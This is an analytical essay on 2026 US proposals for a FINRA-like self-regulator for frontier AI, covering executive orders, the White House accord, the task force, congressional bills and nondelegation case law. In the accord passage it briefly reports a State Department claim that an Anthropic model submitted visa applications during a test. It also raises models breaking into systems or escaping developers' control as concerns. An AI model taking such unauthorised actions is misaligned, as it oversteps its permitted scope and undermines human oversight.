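Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises it. An executive order could not supply that authorisation, so if Trump told the Commerce Department or the SEC to incorporate a FINRA for AI, even a purely voluntary one, the agency would first need an act of Congress.

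A federal agency may still need an act of Congress if it asks a private group to set up the regulator. In the 1990s the Federal Communications Commission directed an association of telephone companies to create two corporations to run subsidies for school internet connections and rural health care. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) concluded in 1998 that the commission had exceeded its authority. The commission later merged both corporations into another private company that administered telephone subsidies.

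The companies are free to form a corporation. An agency could then consult it, sign testing agreements with it and use its standards. Under a 1995 law on technology standards, agencies must use standards from private consensus bodies where practical. The Frontier Model Forum, which Thomas wanted to turn into an SRO, would be an obvious starting point. The government would have to be careful about how much it directed such a body, because the more a private corporation does an agency's work on the agency's instructions, the more it resembles the corporations that the 1945 act restricts.

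American advertising shows what a private body can do without a membership statute. The National Advertising Division reviews whether advertisers' claims are truthful. It cannot fine anyone, but it can refer a company that ignores its decision to the FTC. This works tolerably well because the FTC enforces a law against deceptive advertising. No comparable federal law limits how dangerous a model may be, so a private AI tester would often have no violation to refer to a regulator.

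In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, the division's parent organisation, BBB National Programs, argues that government review may help officials understand AI risks, while independent industry self-regulation is what will help companies manage them. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation programmes, so it would benefit if companies took this advice. The distinction is still fair, because a government office can review a model before release without setting any rules for the industry.

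### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), stayed well inside these limits. Most of it deals with protecting government networks and prosecuting hackers. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking. The measure does not cover whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

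The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. In the text, the 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be some time before the public can use it. Many people instead read the 30 days as a waiting period before public release.

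Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because officials keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that gave the government its full 30 days could not rely on the order to stop officials from blocking the model afterwards.

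Arnold & Porter points out that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. Within a month of the order, the government was approving GPT-5.6 customers one by one, which suggests that informal incentives can be strong.

An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold back American companies in their competition with Chinese ones. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee et al., 2026) reports that he called off the signing by phone only hours beforehand. The White House had already invited the heads of AI companies, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), which describes the June version as nearly identical apart from changes such as the shorter review period. Arnold & Porter also thought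 its core had survived intact. The argument in May therefore led to a review period two thirds shorter, and the order left open what the government would do with the results.

The law firm King & Spalding noted that part of the evaluation will take place out of public view because the benchmark is classified. The voluntary framework was also still unpublished in September, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Trump to release it.

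### The stalled order for an SRO

On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style body. Officials drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. It circulated inside the administration for some weeks, two people who had seen a draft told The Information. On 27 August, the publication reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the effort had stalled.

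*US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the planned body as a public-private organisation that would supervise model releases. That description is hard to reconcile with the June order's rejection of licensing. The draft would have needed a statute to let the body hold back a release, and a body without that power would have added little to the voluntary review that already existed.

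It is unclear why the draft stalled. Political opposition is a plausible reason, since Sacks had attacked government approval of models in July and had helped stop the May order. The administration was also busy with a dispute over banning Chinese open models, which Nvidia and other technology companies opposed. The legal limits described above would have given any official who disliked the draft a respectable argument against it. By early December, the White House had chosen a looser arrangement and showed no sign of reviving the draft.

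### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that the president posted on his social media platform. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI; Microsoft did not sign.

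The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of checks, as set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not break into other systems.
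- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but they will not have section 708's antitrust defence if they do so outside that section. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding, said that AI companies should police themselves, and compared the accord to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) treats that comparison with some irony and sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

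Trump told reporters the same day that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). He named no members. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson. The vice chairs are Ferguson, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, but his present office gives him no comparable power over AI companies.

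A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force then told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They cited no penalty, and it is hard to see which statute would have authorised one.

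The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks, while Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

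The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House published on X. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December auditor requirement by signing a contract before any audit takes place. Semafor still described the accord as "nonbinding" after the deadlines were set, in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control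 Deadlines* (2026).

### The accord beside FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | The accord and task force |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Detailed rules that bind members; the SEC approves most of them and can rewrite any | Four general commitments; companies adopt internal standards |
| Membership | Compulsory by statute for most brokerage firms | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Supervisor | The SEC, with powers and deadlines in the Exchange Act | A task force of officials with no statute behind it |
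| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | None |

The accord is less like FINRA than like the way listed companies check their accounts. They too have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from all of them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress decided that auditors were too close to the companies paying them, and in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors under the SEC's supervision. But AI auditors will have no such inspector, and no common standard to audit against, at least until the companies write one.

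A developer that breaks a promise under the accord could still face legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised an outside audit and never had one. The law is less useful against a developer that commissions a weak audit and describes it accurately. For a first offence, the FTC can usually get an order about future conduct more easily than a fine.

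The government's strongest means of pressure remains the export control power it used in June. That power gives the companies good reason to keep officials happy, but not necessarily to carry out the accord well, because Commerce could restrict a model or leave it alone regardless of whether its developer had met the accord's deadlines. A president could improve on this without Congress by publishing which test results would lead Commerce to require a licence and which would lead it to lift the requirement. Developers would then know what they had to show, though no one could make them join a regulator.

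## What a statute would have to contain

FINRA's authority comes from the Exchange Act, which Congress wrote for the securities business. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) instead attributes that authority to the SEC, which it says "essentially farms out oversight" to FINRA. If that were right, the SEC could delegate the oversight of AI in the same way, and the July plan would need little more than a vote of its commissioners.

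Section 3(a)(26) of the Act limits the term "self-regulatory organization" to securities exchanges, registered securities associations, clearing agencies and, in some cases, a board for municipal bonds. AI developers fit none of these categories, since section 15A admits only brokers and dealers. Section 36 gives the SEC broad power to exempt people from the Act, but the SEC has no matching power to bring a new industry under it.

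The SEC reaches AI companies mainly as issuers, meaning companies that sell shares or other securities. A listed company such as Microsoft must tell investors about material risks, and must report a cyber incident within four business days of concluding that it is material. A private company may not lie to the people it raises money from. The SEC could therefore punish a developer for telling investors that a model had passed a safety test it had failed, but could not require the developer to run the test. Securities law protects investors, so a developer that disclosed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon would have complied with it.

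The SEC could promote model vetting indirectly, through brokerage firms. FINRA could propose a rule that its members use only vetted models in systems that hold customers' accounts, and the SEC could probably approve it under current law as a protection for investors. That would address some of Wall Street's worries about AI-driven hacking and give developers a commercial reason to submit to testing. But the rule would bind only brokers, so hospitals, power companies and hackers could still use unvetted models.

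### An SRO or a government agency

Congress would first have to decide whether it wanted an SRO. Thomas favors one but concedes that the structure is not strictly necessary. His case rests on pay, speed and expertise. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. A hundred of them would cost ten times what Congress approved in January to expand CAISI, but an industry-funded body could afford them. It could also borrow staff from the developers and skip the notice-and-comment procedure that slows federal agencies. Congress could in theory give an agency all of these advantages, but Thomas says it never has, although it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

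He is right about the million-dollar salary but overstates the rest. Fees from drug companies fund a large share of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, and in return the agency accepts target dates for those reviews. Congress lets the SEC and the bank regulators pay more than the ordinary civil service scale. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for something similar for CAISI, with hiring powers like those the Commerce Department received for CHIPS for America, its semiconductor programme. An agency with better pay, industry funding and deadlines would have some precedent, though it would still lose many candidates to higher offers from OpenAI.

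The pay argument also applies to the supervising agency. In Thomas's design, the agency approves the SRO's rules, hears appeals, examines the SRO and writes the rules for open-weight models. It would need people who can tell a good hacking test from a bad one, and it would have to hire them at government rates. With an SRO, the government would need fewer such people, but it would still need some.

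Speed is the weakest of the three arguments. Courts allow private regulators only if the government keeps real control over them, and the Cato Institute points out that this brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. FINRA's eight months on the day-trading rule suggest the same. An SRO would probably be faster than an agency at replacing a test question or hiring a biologist, but not much faster at changing a rule that needs approval.

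Dario Amodei instead proposes a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a model's release. Voters would know whom to blame, and no competitor would sit on the board that judged a model. But the FAA did not have enough staff to certify every part of the Boeing 737 MAX, so it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Congress tightened the rules for delegation in 2020, after two crashes killed 346 people. An agency that knows less than the company it regulates will rely on the company's staff, whether or not Congress intended it. An SRO makes this dependence explicit, and its testers are at least paid by someone other than the developer.

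OpenAI would build on CAISI instead. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

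OpenAI's blueprint says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, yet it leaves each release decision to the company. The plan would require less of a new institution than the other plans would, and a developer would find it hard to sell a model to banks after a government tester had published a warning about it. But the plan would fail if a developer were willing to release the model anyway, which is when a regulator is most needed.

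In September 2026, Graham Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argued that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. Supporters of a statutory SRO could agree, because FINRA works under an agency that can discipline brokerage firms itself. But an industry-funded SRO could hire staff within months, while its supervisor waited for appropriations and security clearances. Until the supervisor had staff, self-regulation would in fact replace public oversight. Congress could prevent this by providing that following the SRO's rules does not count as complying with the law until the supervisor has the staff to review those rules.

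Some conservatives dislike SROs for a different reason. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published a call to abolish FINRA and similar bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". A year later it ran the article suggesting that an SRO for AI might be the best available option. A drafter looking for votes would face objections to private power from both parties.

These arguments favour dividing the work between a private body and a public authority over giving all of it to either one. A private body is well placed to design tests and pay people to run them. Someone answerable to the public should decide whether to keep a finished model off the market. That person needs good advice but does not need to be a highly paid engineer.

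### The choice of supervisor

Congress used to put SROs under independent commissions partly to shield them from politics. Now that the president can remove the heads of such commissions at will, Thomas argues, formal independence is no reason to prefer one agency to another. The choice then depends on whether an agency understands the models, can handle secrets and knows how to supervise a private regulator.

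| Supervisor | AI expertise | Security clearances | Experience with SROs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Little | Not equipped for secret cyber or biological tests | More than any other agency |
| Commerce, with CAISI | Tests frontier models now, with a small staff | Some, but CAISI needs classified computing | None with a private SRO |
| Treasury | Knows financial cybersecurity, does not test models | Yes, for sanctions and intelligence work | None |
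| Energy | National laboratories with supercomputers and weapons scientists | Extensive, for nuclear work | Only through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |
| A new agency | Whatever it can hire | Would start from nothing | None |

The SEC is the obvious choice if the task is supervising an SRO, since it knows how to reject a rule or reverse a penalty, but it is poorly suited to judging models. To decide whether a biology test was hard enough, it would have to ask CAISI or a national laboratory and rely on advice it could not check. A joint committee would not obviously help. Thomas finds such bodies cumbersome, citing the Financial Stability Oversight Council, on which the heads of the financial regulators sit together.

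Treasury has the political momentum, because Bessent helped develop the July plan and the June executive order gave his department a leading part in measuring hacking ability. Thomas objects that it does no technical work close to AI. It would also naturally focus on dangers to banks rather than on, for example, a model that could help someone design a virus.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal preferred the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and run classified supercomputers. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would make developers above a certain amount of computing power submit their models to a testing programme in the department before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Thomas replies that the department lacks a regulatory culture and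 would see every question as an energy question. That is a little unfair, since FERC, which supervises the electricity grid's SRO, is formally part of the department. But FERC runs its own affairs, and its staff are experts in transmission lines rather than AI. The laboratories can test models for whichever agency is in charge, and Hassabis wants his standards body to develop its tests with them.

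Semafor reports that Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new agency, certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Thomas thinks a new agency would offer the cleanest start but would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. Setting it up need not take many years, though. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, partly because it took over staff and powers from existing regulators. An AI agency could take over CAISI in the same way, though it would gain far fewer staff and powers.

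Thomas would place the supervisor in the Commerce Department and build it around two of CAISI's functions, testing models and coordinating with other agencies. These would move out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards and does not regulate. CAISI's work on standards, its relations with foreign institutes and its assessment of adversaries' models would stay at NIST. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official.

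The statute would have to settle when Commerce may use export controls against a model that the SRO has cleared. In 2026, Commerce used an export control letter to shut off two of Anthropic's models. As the SRO's supervisor, it would have both that power and oversight of the SRO's rules, so a developer could pass every test and still lose its market. This worry is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that Commerce exists to promote American business.

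With that settled, Commerce looks like the least bad choice. Few people can judge a test of a frontier model, and most of those in civilian government work at CAISI, which is part of Commerce. By contrast, many lawyers know how to run an SRO, and the statute can copy procedures from the Exchange Act. Commerce also has some experience reviewing rules that an industry helps write. Under the federal fisheries law, it approves or rejects catch rules proposed by regional councils, and many council members earn their living from fishing.

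### Powers the statute would have to grant

The Exchange Act is the oldest model for an AI statute, but two later ones differ from it in useful ways.

Electric utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a large blackout, and for decades they followed its standards voluntarily. In August 2003 another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards, but nobody could fine them for it. Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify a private body to write and enforce reliability standards for the main grid. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards became mandatory in June 2007.

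That was almost two years after the statute, even though NERC already had nearly four decades of standards. The Frontier Model Forum, which according to Lawfare includes every major frontier laboratory except Musk's xAI, has no comparable set of rules to start from.

Horse racing is the newest example. In December 2020, after a series of horse deaths on the track and a doping scandal, Congress recognised a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules under the oversight of the FTC, which had no particular knowledge of horse racing.

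| Power | Brokerage (Exchange Act) | Grid (Federal Power Act) | Horse racing (2020 act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Most firms must join FINRA | Every user, owner and operator of the main grid | Owners, trainers, jockeys and others, who must register |
| Approval of rules | SEC, with approval by default if it misses its deadline | FERC, with no deadline | FTC, within 60 days of publication |
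| Power to write a rule | SEC can amend any rule | FERC can only order a proposal or send one back | FTC can amend any rule, since December 2022 |
| State law | States may police fraud, but may not add capital or margin rules | States may act if consistent with federal standards | Federal rules displace state rules on the same matters |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |

**Compulsory membership.** Under section 215, power companies must follow NERC's standards whether or not they join NERC as voting members. This suits AI better than the FINRA arrangement. Thomas wants foreign developers to obey the SRO's rules without a vote or a board seat, and a duty that applies to everyone who offers a frontier model in the United States would do that. It would also make expulsion unnecessary. NERC relies on fines and orders to fix violations, because disconnecting a utility would black out its customers.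 An AI body would have the same reason not to expel a large developer.

**Approval of rules.** FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when it reviews a standard, but not when it considers the effect on competition. That distinction is worth copying almost word for word. Google may well know more than Commerce about how to test a model for hacking ability, but it does not deserve deference on whether a start-up can afford the test. A grid standard has no force until FERC approves it. This prevents approval by default, but it lets FERC hold up a good standard indefinitely. The 60-day deadline in the horse racing act, without approval by default, might be a fair compromise for AI, with a right to go to court if the agency is late.

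**Power to demand a rule.** In April 2013, gunmen fired on an electricity substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC delivered one in 11 weeks, and FERC took six months to approve it. An industry body can evidently draft quickly when ordered to. But if NERC had produced a useless standard, FERC could only have sent it back.

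Thomas wants the agency supervising an AI SRO to be able to write rules itself, but he worries that a politicised agency could abuse this power and take over the drafting. He would limit its edits to the subjects the statute lists for the SRO and require it to give reasons that a court could review. That seems right, but much would depend on the list. If it covered only hacking and weapons, an agency that became worried about models escaping their developers' control could not write rules about it until Congress amended the statute.

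**Emergency power.** None of the three statutes gives the private body final authority in an emergency. In 2015, Congress gave the Energy Secretary power to order emergency measures for the grid once the president has declared a grid security emergency. The orders lapse after 15 days unless the Secretary reissues them. An AI statute could likewise give emergency power to a government official and leave the SRO to supply the evidence.

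**Antitrust exemption.** Neither the Exchange Act nor section 215 contains a general antitrust exemption. Courts have held that securities regulation implicitly displaces antitrust law where the two conflict, but they do so reluctantly, and a new AI body could wait years for such a ruling. It would be better to put an exemption in the statute. It should cover rules the supervisor has approved and the meetings needed to draft them, but not agreements on prices or pay. Release dates are harder to handle, because competitors should not agree on when to launch their products, yet a rule requiring 30 days of testing is in effect an agreement about launch dates. The exemption would have to allow that rule while forbidding competitors from discussing launch dates among themselves.

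California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, and OpenAI wants Congress to adopt their common elements nationally and then override the state laws. California has since gone further. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more acts. Under one, a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

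A national rule makes more sense for frontier AI models than for electricity. New York may set stricter reliability rules for its own part of the grid because that equipment stays in the state, but a developer cannot easily train a safer version of its model just for Californians. If Congress overrides state laws on the day it passes the statute, there could be a gap before the SRO issues its first rules. NERC's first rules came two years after its statute. To avoid this gap, the statute could keep each state law in force until an approved federal rule on the same subject takes effect.

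**Expiry date.** No SRO statute has an expiry date, and a body that might vanish in three years would struggle to hire. There is still good reason to make Congress review the statute, because nobody knows what a dangerous model will look like in 2030. A milder way to force a review is to require regular self-assessments, as FERC's regulations require of NERC every five years. A stronger way is to have only the override of state laws expire unless Congress renews it. Developers badly want that override, so they would have to return to Congress and explain how the SRO was doing. If the whole statute expired, they could just wait for the SRO's authority to end.

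### The bills of 2026

No leading bill of 2026 would create an SRO, as far as the published terms show. The most developed is a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June they released a discussion draft of a much larger Great American AI Act, which would have written CAISI into law and overridden state laws on model development for three years. That override could have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI did not support the draft in its current form, and that Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, signalled support for a broader override of state law.

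The sponsors, joined by two more members from each party, then introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Obernolte's office calls it a "national, risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a private, independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess its handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months, including risk from models it uses only internally. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its tests and methods for approval and explain how it will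 keep them up to date. It could lose the licence if its tests and methods become obsolete. This is a clever way to deal with slow rulemaking, because a verifier can improve its tests without waiting for a new federal rule.

The standard the verifiers apply is much vaguer. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely and how large both are. A verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and developers would have good reason to hire the more lenient one. The bill seems designed to address this danger, since it would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the market for verifiers and on their independence.

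No developer would need permission to release a model. It would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the day of release, and the government could step in only through an emergency order. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The steps after that are these:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which can suspend the model or restrict who uses it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
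2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing adequate evidence.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

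Until the final order was issued, courts could intervene only on a constitutional claim. A developer could therefore lose a model for 45 days without a judge reviewing the reasons, whereas Anthropic's entire suspension in June lasted 18 days. But the developer would receive much that Anthropic did not, including a description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

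Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department has published methods for one. A Secretary who published no methods would therefore need less technical evidence to issue an order. A deadline for publishing the methods would close this gap.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors presumably had the June directive in mind, but the clause might not have stopped it. Commerce could say it was acting on an ordinary national security concern that fell short of imminent catastrophe. The clause would then not apply and Commerce could still use the export control letter, so officials would be freer to act when they alleged a less serious danger.

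Of the listed powers, the bill covers compulsion and emergencies well. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model. Commerce would write the rules, so there would be no private rules to approve or rewrite. The bill has no antitrust exemption, which matters less when competitors are not drafting rules together, though OpenAI wants legal certainty for developers to share information about threats and incidents. The override of state law covers transparency, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, and unlike the one in the June draft, it has no expiry date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit over whether California's existing law survives.

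A FINRA-style SRO would not easily fit into this scheme. To license a verifier, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry, and a body with Google and OpenAI on its board would have trouble showing that. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July. It relies more on the intelligence agencies than the House bill does. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency their model's weights (the trained parameters) at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also place an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST (U.S. Senate, 2026). A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the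 model stayed available. That minimum is about half an hour's revenue for a developer just large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, with revenue of $5 billion over three years.

On 29 September, Warner tried to pass a different bill for mandatory review, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Any one senator can block this shortcut, and Ted Cruz of Texas did (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two weeks earlier, John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican, had tried the same shortcut for his AI Emergency Button Act and also failed (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Neither bill came to a vote, so the defeats don't show how many senators would support such a bill.

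Meanwhile, a bipartisan group of senators had been drafting a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The White House signed its voluntary accord with the companies the same day, which may have given hesitant senators a reason to wait.

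On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with Commerce and assess developers periodically, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. But under Anthropic's draft, a judge in Washington would have to order the halt, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The House bill lets the Secretary act before a judge is involved.

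That order of events explains much of the anger that followed. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The June directive supports this argument, since Commerce then needed only a letter, but it also shows why a developer would want a judge involved. Both concerns are reasonable. Still, a court hearing before any halt is an odd requirement for a risk that is by definition imminent, and it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for an agency that could block releases from its first day.

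Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had been making openly since June. After the criticism, it promised to rewrite part of the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that this Congress does not pass before the next one convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A drafter who wanted an SRO could still start from the FRONTIER Act, keeping its emergency orders nearly as they are and widening the exclusivity clause to cover export controls on any model the SRO had cleared. The SRO would take over writing test standards, under a duty to comply like the one in section 215, and Commerce would gain the power to rewrite them, as the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. The licensed verifiers could still run the tests, so developers would help write the standards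 but would not assess the results.

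## Whether the Constitution allows it

No court has ruled on a private regulator for AI. The closest precedents concern stockbrokers, coal mines, passenger trains and racehorses. They suggest that a private body may draft rules and test models as long as a government agency makes the final decisions, but that it runs a serious legal risk if it punishes companies on its own authority.

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, has written in most detail about whether the Constitution allows a FINRA for AI. His August 2026 paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, accepts that there is a serious case for giving private experts regulatory power because the government has limited expertise and slow procedures, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). But Frazier thinks that supporters may not fully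 acknowledge the constitutional barriers. His *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026) argues that overcoming those barriers requires closer supervision, which takes away some of the speed that made a private body attractive. A designer therefore has to consider how much each remedy would slow the regulator.

### Private nondelegation: writing the rules

The private nondelegation doctrine bars private bodies from exercising government power without real government control. The Supreme Court set its limits in two coal cases. In the first, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a 1935 law that let the producers of two thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules were often business rivals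 of the people who had to obey them.

Congress tried again in 1937. This time boards of producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the new law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission now set the prices.

Congress fixed the horse racing law of 2020 in a similar way. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the FTC had too little control over the private racing authority's rules because it could only check whether they were consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's view, according to the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). Congress then let the FTC rewrite the rules,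 using wording from FINRA's statute. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system accept it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

Under the electricity law, FERC can reject a standard but cannot rewrite it. Copying that limit in an AI statute would create a needless constitutional risk. Congress should from the start give the supervising agency the power to rewrite the AI body's rules, even if the agency rarely uses it.

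The Supreme Court most recently addressed the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Each quarter, a private company that administers telephone subsidies estimates how much money the subsidies will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set a charge on phone companies. Under the commission's regulations, the figures take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days, but the Court upheld the arrangement because the commission kept the power to decide.

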